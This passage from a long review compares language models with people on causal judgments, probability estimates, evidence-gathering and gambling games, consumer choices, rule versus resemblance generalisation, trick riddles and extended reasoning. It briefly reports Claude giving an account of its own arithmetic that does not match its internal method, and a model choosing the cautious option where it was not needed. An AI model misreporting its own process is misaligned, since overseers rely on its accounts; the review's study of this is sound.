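| Cause, given no effect | 2 | 2 |

Only the first and third answers should change much. If the model's answers simply drifted towards the middle of the scale, the last answer would also rise from 2 towards 50, so the experiment could distinguish this drift from an allowance for other causes. The two versions would need to be the same length, because even irrelevant text raises the leak of most models.

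A further version could state that the causes often fail to produce the effect. This should lower the strengths without changing the leak, and would show whether each number responds separately to the assumption it is named after.

There is a precedent with people. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, in which students read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. Some also read that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, which is a second cause. Others read that she will study late if the library stays open, which is a further requirement. *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (2022) gives the share of students who drew each conclusion:

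| | One statement | Second cause added | Requirement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| She studies late, so she has an essay | 71% | 13% | 54% |
| She doesn't study late, so she has no essay | 92% | 96% | 33% |

The second cause nearly eliminated the first conclusion but did not change the second. The noisy-OR formula predicts this pattern, because other causes affect the calculation when the effect is present but not when it is absent. The extra requirement mainly affected the second conclusion, as lowering the causal strength should. The students drew yes-or-no conclusions rather than estimating probabilities, but their answers show that a single sentence can change how people treat unstated causes without making them more hesitant about everything.

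Studies of language models have come close to this experiment. Corr2Cause items include the statement that the variables form "a closed system", but the answers are yes or no, so there is no leak to fit. An experiment in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) added participants' comments that brought new considerations into a scenario. Language models matched people's judgments much less well than a system that uses a language model to build a small probabilistic model of each scenario. That comparison measures closeness to people's judgments, so it doesn't show whether the language models gave the new considerations too little weight or too much.

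## Small models fitted to choices, learning and probability estimates

The finding that most language models are more rule-like than people comes from eleven questions about two causes, which is a narrow test. It would mean more if it also held when language models estimate other probabilities, gather evidence, gamble or shop. Researchers have studied all of these tasks, often by fitting small models to choices instead of stated probabilities.

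We learn less about a belief from a choice than from a probability estimate. Suppose two people both put the chance of rain at 60% every morning. One always takes an umbrella, and the other takes one on six days out of ten. The first person's choices are deterministic, even though the belief behind them is graded.

### Stated probabilities for everyday events

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to judge 210 inferences. One example is "A drought occurred in the region. How likely is it that the crops perished?" Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference on a slider from 0 to 100, and each model rated it 30 times.

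People's ratings covered much of the scale, while the models rarely gave answers near the middle. The models' median answers were close to people's only for inferences that people thought very likely or very unlikely. A second group of people reproduced the first group's medians across the whole scale, so people's intermediate ratings weren't just noise. They also weren't averages of two groups with opposing views, because a statistical test found no separate clusters in people's ratings of any inference.

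Kamath and colleagues also found that the models' answers almost never varied as much as people's. This is weaker evidence, because it compares 30 different people with one model asked 30 times. It would be fairer to compare the model with one person asked 30 times.

These results show that the models' extreme answers carry over to other questions, but not that their rule-like reasoning does. A model that rates it nearly certain that the crops perished is treating drought as close to sufficient for crop loss. If it gives a rating near 0 to another effect of drought, such as contaminated water, it is treating drought as a very weak cause of that effect. Both answers are extreme, but only the first is rule-like in the sense used for the collider. The leak can't be estimated, because no item measures how likely the crops are to perish without a drought.

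The wording of a question also affects how extreme the answers are. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked language models how likely a statement was, before and after they read a new piece of information. The models had to give either a single probability or five candidate probabilities with weights. In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the five weighted estimates were at the ends of the scale less often than the single estimates, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Dettki and colleagues always ask for one number, so their index of rule-likeness might fall if they asked for five weighted ones.

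Models also tend to give round numbers. Jhang cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence in their own answers was mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. Rounding to the nearest 5 moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain the gap between people and models on the collider. But it could turn a leak of 0.02 into 0, so a fitted leak of exactly 0 doesn't show that a model treats other causes as impossible.

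### Estimates that don't fit together

Models other than GPT-4 also give probability estimates that contradict each other. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2) on 24 pairs of events. One pair was rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. The chance that a day is rainy, plus the chance that it is cold but not rainy, should equal the chance that it is rainy or cold. The models' estimates broke rules like this one in the same pattern as people's.

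A theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains the pattern. Someone who wants to know how often it rains imagines N days and counts the rainy ones. To allow for the small sample, they then add β extra rainy days and β extra dry ones. If θ is the underlying probability of rain, the average estimate is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight imagined days and β = 1, the average estimate is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls estimates towards 50%. If the underlying probabilities are 50% for rainy, 20% for cold but not rainy, and 70% for rainy or cold, the average estimates are 50%, 26% and 66%. The first two add up to 76%, 10 points more than the third, because the extra 0.1 is added twice on one side and only once on the other. A rule with two more terms on one side than on the other would be off by 20 points.

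Someone who always answered 50% would break the rules in a similar way, so Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times to see how much the answers varied. The other three models' answers, like GPT-4's, varied most near the middle of the scale, as the sampler predicts. With the numbers above, its estimates should have a standard deviation of 14 points for an event with a 50% chance and 6 points for an event with a 5% chance.

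In a rival theory, people misread some of the days they recall instead of adding imaginary ones. If they misread one day in ten, the average estimate is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which is also 0.8θ + 0.1. As in Hoffman's problem, two procedures produce the same averages. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data don't separate the two theories, but they prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of a mathematical parallel between Bayesian inference and predicting the next word.

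Like hesitation with the slider, this pull could make a rule-like person look graded. Suppose the person imagines only two cases per question, with β = 1. Their average answers would be 25 with neither cause present, 75 with one and 75 with both. The fits to the New York students give about 24, 72 and at least 90. The first two numbers are close, but the third is too high. The students thought two causes were more effective than one, which a person with purely rule-like beliefs would not think, however much they hedged.

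The larger models in each family were more coherent than the smaller ones. Jhang reports that Imran and colleagues later found, in 2025, a correlation of 0.91 between a measure of coherence and the logarithm of model size. Imran and colleagues read probabilities directly from the networks' outputs instead of asking for a number, so their result may not fully apply to stated estimates.

### Gathering evidence, then choosing

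The button game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates collecting evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round. The player then names the biased button, and only this answer earns points.

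Guiomar and colleagues fitted the same small model to 38 agents: language models in 36 conditions, an optimal player, and 46 people pooled together, who had played 100 games each. The model starts from the exact probability that each button is the biased one and allows for several departures. Memory describes whether early or late evidence counts too much, and 0 is perfect. Sampling gain is how strongly the evidence guides the next press, and final-choice sharpness is how strongly it guides the final answer. Inertia is a tendency to press the same button again. Other parameters capture a bias towards particular buttons and a failure to notice which are unavailable.

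| | Optimal player | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | −0.004 | 0.081 | −0.037 | −0.005 |
| Sampling gain | 3.76 | 1.74 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Final-choice sharpness | 10.51 | 1.71 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| Inertia | 0.65 | 0.06 | 1.45 | 0.05 |

A player with a sharpness of 1 chooses each button as often as it is likely to be the biased one. Suppose the evidence gives the four buttons probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If we ignore memory and bias, this player would choose the most likely button 60% of the time. A player with GPT-5's sharpness at low effort would choose it 48% of the time. People would choose it 80% of the time, and GPT-5 at high effort 87%.

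At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost independently of the evidence. Because of its inertia, pressing a button multiplied the odds of pressing it again by about four. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% chance of being the biased one, given the evidence it had seen. At high effort, which Guiomar and colleagues call extended reasoning, this rose to 80%. Judging from the reported losses across games of all lengths, GPT-5 was right about 45% of the time at low effort and 60% at high effort. People were right 61% of the time, and the optimal player 68%.

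People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. The eight models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through wrong button presses and 2.9 through wrong conclusions. Guiomar and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning helps models use the evidence they have much more than it helps them collect it.

The fitted model predicted held-out games better than a baseline for every agent, but the baseline used only how often the agent chose each button, so the model would beat it for almost any player who used the evidence. A harder test compared the losses in games simulated from the fitted parameters with those in the real games. The two correlated at 0.95 for losses from the final choice and 0.75 for losses from sampling. Guiomar and colleagues also ran the recovery check that is missing from the collider studies, so their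 parameters are better supported.

### Learning which decks pay

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards without knowing what they pay. Two decks give large rewards but even larger penalties, so the other two are better in the long run. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with 120 runs of each of five language models, over 80 rounds. All five models beat people, and four came close to two standard strategies from computer science for such problems.

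The small model keeps a running value for each deck. After every round, it multiplies the old values by a number between 0 and 1 and adds the latest outcome to the chosen deck's value. Li and colleagues call this number the learning rate, but it measures retention, because old outcomes lose influence more slowly when it is high. Outcome sensitivity is how much more a large win or loss counts than a small one, and loss aversion is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Choice consistency is how reliably the player picks the deck with the highest value.

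| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Choice consistency | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Outcome sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Loss aversion | 1.10 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.87 |
| Good decks, last ten rounds | 62% | 71% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

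At the retention rate fitted to people's choices, an outcome keeps only 3% of its weight after ten rounds, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues write that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, but the paper's formula implies the reverse. The difference may have little to do with learning, because every prompt listed all the earlier choices and outcomes, while people saw only each round's result and a running total and had to remember the rest.

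A single parameter can mislead. Gemini's average choice consistency equals people's, yet by the end it chose a good deck 97% of the time and people only 62%. Consistency multiplies the deck values, and Gemini's values grow much larger because it retains more, so the same consistency makes its choices far more predictable. If a player drew from one deck every round and it always paid the same amount, the deck's value would level off at 3.4 times that payoff with people's retention, but would reach about 50 times the payoff by round 80 with Gemini's.

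In a second game, the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bets on the guess. The player can see the odds from the number of boxes of each colour. All five models chose the more common colour nearly every time, even when the split was six to four. People did so less reliably.

Li and colleagues conclude from the fitted parameters that the models exaggerate probabilities, seeing likely events as even likelier than they are. But their formula uses one quantity both as the probability that the player picks red and as the player's belief that red will win. If a player knows that red has a 60% chance and sensibly picks it every time, the formula therefore treats the player as almost certain that red will win. The distortion parameter reached 4.98 for GPT-4o and 4.99 for o4-mini, and the fit's upper limit was 5. With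 six red boxes and no colour bias, even a value of 5 predicts red only 88% of the time, so the limit probably kept the estimates from going higher. The umbrella example involves the same confusion, since someone can always take an umbrella without being sure of rain.

### A jar of jam as a treat or a staple

Most of these studies test whether a small model fits. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, instead tested two predictions of a theory of human choice separately. According to the theory, a shopper in an organic farm shop sees jam as a treat, and so pays more attention to quality and less to price. In a convenience store, the same shopper sees jam as a staple and pays more attention to price. The theory therefore predicts first that the expensive jam will be more popular in the farm shop, and second that the shop has this effect by changing how much price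 and quality count.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 12 language models with 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product. Before each choice, the prompt either gave no context or used one of five kinds of cue to describe the purchase as a treat or as a practical matter. For example, some prompts said that the buyer had recently earned a small reward, and others that the buyer was paying with a gift card.

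The first prediction held for every model. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often with a treat cue as with a practical one.

To test the second prediction, Sun and colleagues varied prices and quality slightly and fitted a regression to the choices of ten of the models. The regression separates a general shift towards the premium product from a change in how much price and quality matter. The theory requires price to matter less and quality more. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, just one occurred in 62%, and neither occurred in 12%. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, both would go the right way in 25% of cases, so the models did little better than chance.

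The models did choose sensibly in other ways. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. That conclusion assumes the theory is right about people, because no people answered the same questions. Still, the work shows that matching choices aren't enough to establish a shared mechanism. A model with a general bias toward premium products in a farm shop would also choose the expensive jam, without giving quality any extra weight.

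With reasoning switched on, four Qwen models from Alibaba gave less weight to price and more to quality when the cue was an explicit instruction to focus on the user's experience. The effects of the other, less explicit cues remained inconsistent.

### Sharp choices and rule-like judgments

Each row of the next table gives a parameter that is higher when answers or choices are more decisive. The scales differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. The last row comes from a third game that Li and colleagues used, in which players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

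| Task | Parameter | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes, one effect | Background-adjusted causal strength | 0.39 | Higher in 22 of 29 settings |
| Button game | Sampling gain | 1.74 | 0.45 to 0.79 with extended reasoning |
| Button game | Final-choice sharpness | 1.71 | 1.60 to 2.06 with extended reasoning |
| Iowa Gambling Task | Choice consistency | 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Cambridge Gambling Task | Consistency of bets | 15.9 | 5.5 to 7.2 for three models, 49 and 125 for two |
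| Card sorting | Choice consistency | 0.36 | 0.43 to 0.55 |

The models are not generally more decisive than people. In the button game, evidence influenced the presses of all eight models with extended reasoning less than it influenced people's, and only five of the eight made sharper final choices than people. Without extended reasoning, most models made less sharp final choices than people. The gambling rows need the same caution as Gemini's result, because each consistency parameter multiplies values that depend on the other parameters.

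Two models that also answered the collider questions show that decisiveness there is a poor guide to decisiveness in choice tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were both near the top of the causal index. Yet in the button game, Gemini's final choices were slightly less sharp than people's even with extended reasoning (1.61 against 1.71), and much less sharp at low effort (0.54). GPT-4o's bets in the Cambridge task were less consistent than people's.

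These results are compatible because the parameters describe different things. Sharpness and consistency describe how a belief becomes a choice, while the causal index describes the belief itself, including its allowance for unmentioned causes. None of the choice tasks measures that allowance. The rules of the button game specify that exactly one button is biased and how often each kind shows red, so a player has no reason to consider anything else. In the Cambridge task the odds are displayed, and in the Iowa task the payoffs come from the decks alone.

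Researchers could bring the two closer with a small change to the button game. They would leave out the statement that one button is biased, and ask after every press how likely it is that no button is biased. A player who assumes a closed world, in which one button must be biased, would answer close to 0 throughout. A player who allows for the possibility that none is would start higher and lower the estimate as one button kept showing red. Both players could still make the same final choice.

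## Experiments on whether models extend rules or follow resemblance

A good fit can't show whether a model applies a rule about causes or copies the answer to a similar puzzle. To tell these apart, psychologists use a new case where the rule and resemblance to past examples predict different answers.

### One combination left out

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted this method for machine learning. The learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. A green diamond is a "dax", while a purple diamond and a purple circle are both "feps". The learner then has to name a green circle, which it has never seen.

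Colour alone accounts for all three names, so a learner who follows the simplest rule answers "dax". A learner who goes by resemblance compares the green circle with each remembered object. The green circle shares its colour with the green diamond, a dax, and its shape with the purple circle, a fep, so this learner gives each answer half the time. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, people typically answer "dax".

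Answering "fep" isn't proof of resemblance, because some learners simply pick up shapes more easily than colours. The full design therefore has three training sets, always followed by the same green circle:

| Objects in training | Answer by rule | Answer by resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
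| Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

The first set measures any preference for colour or shape. The resemblance score is accuracy after the second set minus accuracy after the third. A learner that follows the rule is right every time after both, so it scores 0. A learner that relies on resemblance drops from 100% to 50%, so it scores 0.5.

Dasgupta and colleagues checked the score on programs whose strategy they already knew. A linear classifier, which separates the two names with a straight line, scored 0. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to stored examples, scored high. Neural networks scored in between, and larger ones relied more on resemblance. After further tests with text and images, they concluded that standard neural networks rely mostly on resemblance.

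### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

A language model can use information stored in its weights during training or information in the prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used the third training set to compare the two. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial data. When the three combinations were part of the training data, the networks always applied the rule to the fourth. When the three appeared only in the prompt, the networks chose each name equally often, as a learner who goes by resemblance would.

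By contrast, a language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule when given colour words, shape words and nonsense names in its prompt. A model with one billion parameters went almost entirely by resemblance. Chan and colleagues suggested that large models learn to apply rules from language, which contains many rules. They supported this by showing that a small transformer also applied the rule to examples in its prompt after training on prompts that required it.

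Later studies show that the contrast Chan and colleagues found between weights and prompt in small transformers doesn't hold generally. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave pretrained language models new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. The models sometimes generalised better from the prompt, and surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used invented formal languages and found that most models generalised better from fine-tuning, at least when the test came from the same language as the examples. Which source leads to broader generalisation therefore depends on the task.

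Rules and resemblance can also be hard to tell apart when a language model answers from what it already knows. Given an analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to what?", a model could follow a rule, taking the step from "king" to "queen" and repeating it from "man", or it could use a simpler strategy and pick a word close in meaning to "man". *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared one such rule with two strategies based on similarity. All three fit the answers of language models better than those of people. The rule placed 86% of the models' answers among its top 0.1% of candidates, and the similarity strategies placed 89% and 85% there. Because these scores are so close, the rule's good fit is weak evidence that the models used it.

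None of these experiments directly predicts how a model will answer the collider questions. Those prompts state that each cause can produce the effect, so the model doesn't have to infer a rule from examples.

### Known urns and new urns

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a question is new to it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on data they generated themselves.

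In the simplest of the three tasks, the network receives a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. All the training series come from a fixed set of urns. A memorising predictor works out which of these urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor treats every mix of colours as possible and estimates the mix from the balls alone.

Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. The balls now come from a new urn that is 60% red. The table gives each predictor's probability, in percent, that the next ball is red.

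| Balls seen so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 6 red out of 10 | 76 | 58 |
| 60 red out of 100 | 80 | 60 |

When the balls come from an urn that wasn't in training, the memorising predictor assigns more probability to the wrong urn as the evidence accumulates. It does better than the generalising predictor when the balls come from a training urn. After 8 red balls in 10 draws from the 80% urn, it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red, while the generalising predictor gives 75%.

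Both predictors follow Bayes' rule and differ only in which urns they treat as possible. In this respect they are closer to the closed-world and open-world readings of a causal story than to Dasgupta's two learners. In another of the three tasks, labelling noisy items, the generalising predictor finds the label by matching an item to an earlier one in the same series, so generalising in that task depends on resemblance.

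The networks behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few training urns and like the generalising one when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalised at first and switched to memorising as training continued.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the networks' outputs as a weighted average of the two predictors. The memorising predictor has weight w, the generalising one has weight 1 − w, and

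w = 1 / (1 + exp(−η))

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error on the training data is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexities by compressing each predictor's code and data into the smallest file they could. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, so its file grows with the number of urns. Only α, β and γ are adjustable.

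The first term of η rewards a better fit to the training data, and the second penalises complexity. Suppose α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.1 and the complexity penalty is 10. After 2,500 training steps, η is 5 − 10 = −5, and the memorising predictor's weight is below 1%. After 10,000 steps the two terms are equal and the weight is 50%, and after 22,500 steps it is above 99%. If more urns doubled the penalty and nothing else changed, the weight would reach 50% after 40,000 steps instead of 10,000.

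The fit was very close. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated it for 72 combinations of task, network size and other settings. For each combination, they used the same three fitted values across many amounts of training and numbers of training tasks. The average R² was 0.97 in the task about linear relations, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task. In the labelling task, the fitted predictions agreed with the networks' outputs at an average rate of 0.92.

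This fit is more persuasive than the collider fits, in which the leak and strengths could take any values, because the researchers controlled the training data. Those data fully determine each predictor's output, so the program can adjust only the weight, which must follow one equation across all the conditions.

The experimenters could also change the training and check whether the strategy changed as predicted. The equation implies that the switch to memorising takes disproportionately longer as the number of urns grows, and it did, although for the last two points the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. No comparable test exists for the leak fitted to a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model on stories with more unmentioned causes.

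Even so, the fit doesn't establish that a network contains two separate predictors. After 6 red balls out of 10, an equal mixture of the two gives 67%, but a single procedure could give the same number. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted only series from the training urns, where the two predictors disagree less than they can on new urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) extends the comparison to series in which each item can depend on the one before. It uses four predictors and again finds networks that generalise for a while and then memorise.

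### Plain questions that look like riddles

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is called Sunday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, but asking how this is possible still looks like a riddle.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs and asked each of nine language models every question ten times. On average, the models answered 84.9% of the riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the plain look-alikes. A group of 100 adults showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes correctly.

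The next table shows five of the models. The third column gives the share of look-alikes that were answered as if they contained a trick, which for the models is estimated from a regression. For the last column, the models saw the first 40% of each riddle and had to continue it from memory.

| | Riddles correct | Look-alikes correct | Trick answers to look-alikes | Riddles completed almost word for word |
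|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 81% | 12% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 3% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 37% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 68% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 78% | 43% |

When a model could reproduce more of a riddle, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to answer the look-alike correctly. This suggests the models often retrieved a known answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got most of the look-alikes right, so a model can memorise a riddle and still answer correctly when the question changes.

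Fascendini and colleagues found that the share of the models' answers that assumed a trick fell from 82.7% on the riddles to 49.7% on the look-alikes. Only the change in wording could have caused the drop, so the content did affect the models' answers, though less than it affected people's. Their conclusion that the models don't evaluate the content of a problem to decide whether it needs a trick is therefore stronger than their own results support.

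The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the models. Asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event suggests that there is a catch, so it can be reasonable to look for one. Each person answered three riddles and three look-alikes in random order and could have noticed that some of the questions were plain, but the models saw each question separately. Giving the models the same mix of questions, or giving each person only one, would make the comparison fairer.

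### Does extended thinking help?

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model in their study used extended reasoning, also called thinking. However, they describe switching this setting off only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that even with the setting off, models often kept reasoning visibly, especially on open-ended questions, which most riddles are.

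In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with thinking on and off. They changed a detail in classic puzzles to make the solution trivial. For example, in their version of Fibonacci's puzzle about multiplying rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. The table shows accuracy on 80 such puzzles.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
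|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

Thinking made three of the four models worse. The models often mentioned the changed detail in their reasoning and then explained it away. In the rabbit puzzle, one model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and solved the original problem. Even among Qwen3-32B's attempts that recognized the changed conditions, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

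*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with 149 altered puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, solved 60%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. But the models may differ in other ways that explain o3's higher score. The intended answers to some of the puzzles are also debatable. In one, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is that they can't collide. The models answered as if each ant picked its own direction at random, which is how many people would read the puzzle too.

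Longer thinking can also make models more easily distracted by a question's resemblance to a familiar problem. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two objects in a question worded like a famous paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when asked to think for longer. o3 did better when the prompt contained more irrelevant text, perhaps because the paradox was harder to recognise.

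More recent models do better on everyday problems. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, at their default reasoning settings, on 100 pairs of practical questions in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 made the more cautious choice in every case that required it, but also in 18% of the cases that didn't, compared with 10% for people. DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart about as well as people did. The figures for people somewhat overstate how well they do, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

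### A strict rule that appearance can trigger

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most rule-like answers to the collider questions, and those answers barely changed when Dettki replaced the names with random strings. But the model answered fewer than half of the look-alike riddles correctly. GPT-4.1, another model with a very high causal index, answered 46% of them correctly.

These results are compatible if the form of a question determines which rule a model applies. A model that recognises a riddle would look for a trick, and one that recognises a story about two causes would apply the rule that either cause is enough. It may then apply that rule strictly and consistently. That would also explain Gemini's stability, since all of Dettki's prompts share one layout.

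There is some direct evidence that wording can affect which strategy a model uses. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from other models' written reasoning. Small changes to the first words of a reply could switch them between working straight through a problem and going back to check their steps. Their choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem.

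Some mistakes of this kind, however, do not involve a strict rule. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. A model that followed the rule "the car must be there, so drive" would prefer driving equally strongly at every distance. *The Model Says Walk* measured the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. All seven became steadily more likely to choose driving as the distance grew, just as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only increased their preference for driving by a roughly constant amount.

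OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that usually chose to drive to the car wash at short distances, but the same pattern explains its answers. For coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking a probability of about 71%. For a car wash at that distance, the constant push toward driving would lower this to about 17%. *The Model Says Walk* makes no claim about what happens inside the models, but their answers look like the result of weighing two considerations. A model can therefore give the answer a rule requires without following the rule.

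Researchers could turn the collider prompt into the equivalent of a look-alike riddle by changing one clause. The prompt would keep its two causal statements and its questions, but say that the effect occurs only when both causes are present. A rule-like reasoner with priors of 50% should then lower the chance of the effect when only one cause is present from 100% to 0%. When the effect and one cause are present, it should raise the chance of the other cause from 50% to 100%. A model that responded only to the form of the prompt would still answer 100% and 50%.

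## Evidence from written reasoning and from inside the network

Two systems can give the same answer to every question and still work in different ways. A leak or a causal strength fitted to answers therefore describes only those answers, and a claim about the procedure that produced them needs other evidence. Researchers can look for that evidence in the reasoning a language model writes before answering, or in its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers.

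The collider studies analyse only the final number a model gives, even when it reasons in writing first, and they don't look inside the network. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Dettki points out that these companies keep their models' activations and training data private. Dettki and colleagues therefore describe patterns of behaviour, although Dettki goes further in the thesis and credits two Gemini models with genuine causal computations.

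### Addition without carrying

A summary can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the method behind it. The formula x + y predicts the answers of anyone who adds correctly, and it has no numbers to fit. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One approximated the sum, and the other determined that its last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

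A year earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had found that several open models did arithmetic in a less orderly way. Many neurons each applied a narrow rule of thumb, such as favouring answers in a certain range, and their combined effect produced the correct answer. A model like this can get most sums right without any step that corresponds to carrying.

Summaries based on a network's internals can also be inaccurate. In 2024 Friedman and colleagues simplified the internal vectors of small transformers, for example by sorting them into a few clusters. One of their tasks used strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match an opening one. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of string, but less so on new kinds, such as strings with deeper nesting. Sometimes only the original handled the new cases correctly, and sometimes only the simplified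 version did.

By this standard, the held-out questions in the collider studies are familiar data, because they concern the same two causes in the same stories as the questions used for fitting. We can't tell from Gemini 2.5 Pro's held-out R² of 0.998 whether the formula would still predict its answers to questions with five causes, or with a cause that prevents the effect.

### One leak in eleven separate prompts

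Each of the eleven questions goes into its own prompt, and the language model carries nothing over from one to the next. So although a fitted leak suggests a single estimate of the unmentioned causes, the language model may not use the same estimate for every question.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) examined how this separation affects probability estimates. Estimates from separate conversations contradicted each other, but they became consistent when the model could see its earlier judgments. The paper takes this to mean that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but lack "a persistent common representation" to apply them to. The consistent answers may have a simpler explanation. A model that sees it has given rain a 70% chance can subtract to get 30% for no rain, whatever it would have said about rain in another conversation.

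The collider studies are more informative because they used separate prompts, so Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have adjusted its later answers to fit its earlier ones. The network either reconstructs nearly the same assumption about other causes from every prompt or reaches consistent answers without representing such an assumption. The fitted leak is equally compatible with both explanations.

### What written reasoning can add

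Suppose a lamp lights only when two particular switches on a panel of 16 are both on, and a record of trials lists which switches were on each time and whether the lamp lit. You could find the right pair by checking each of the 120 possible pairs against all the trials, or by going through the trials one by one and crossing off the pairs that each trial rules out. Both methods lead to the same pair, so your answer wouldn't show which one you had used.

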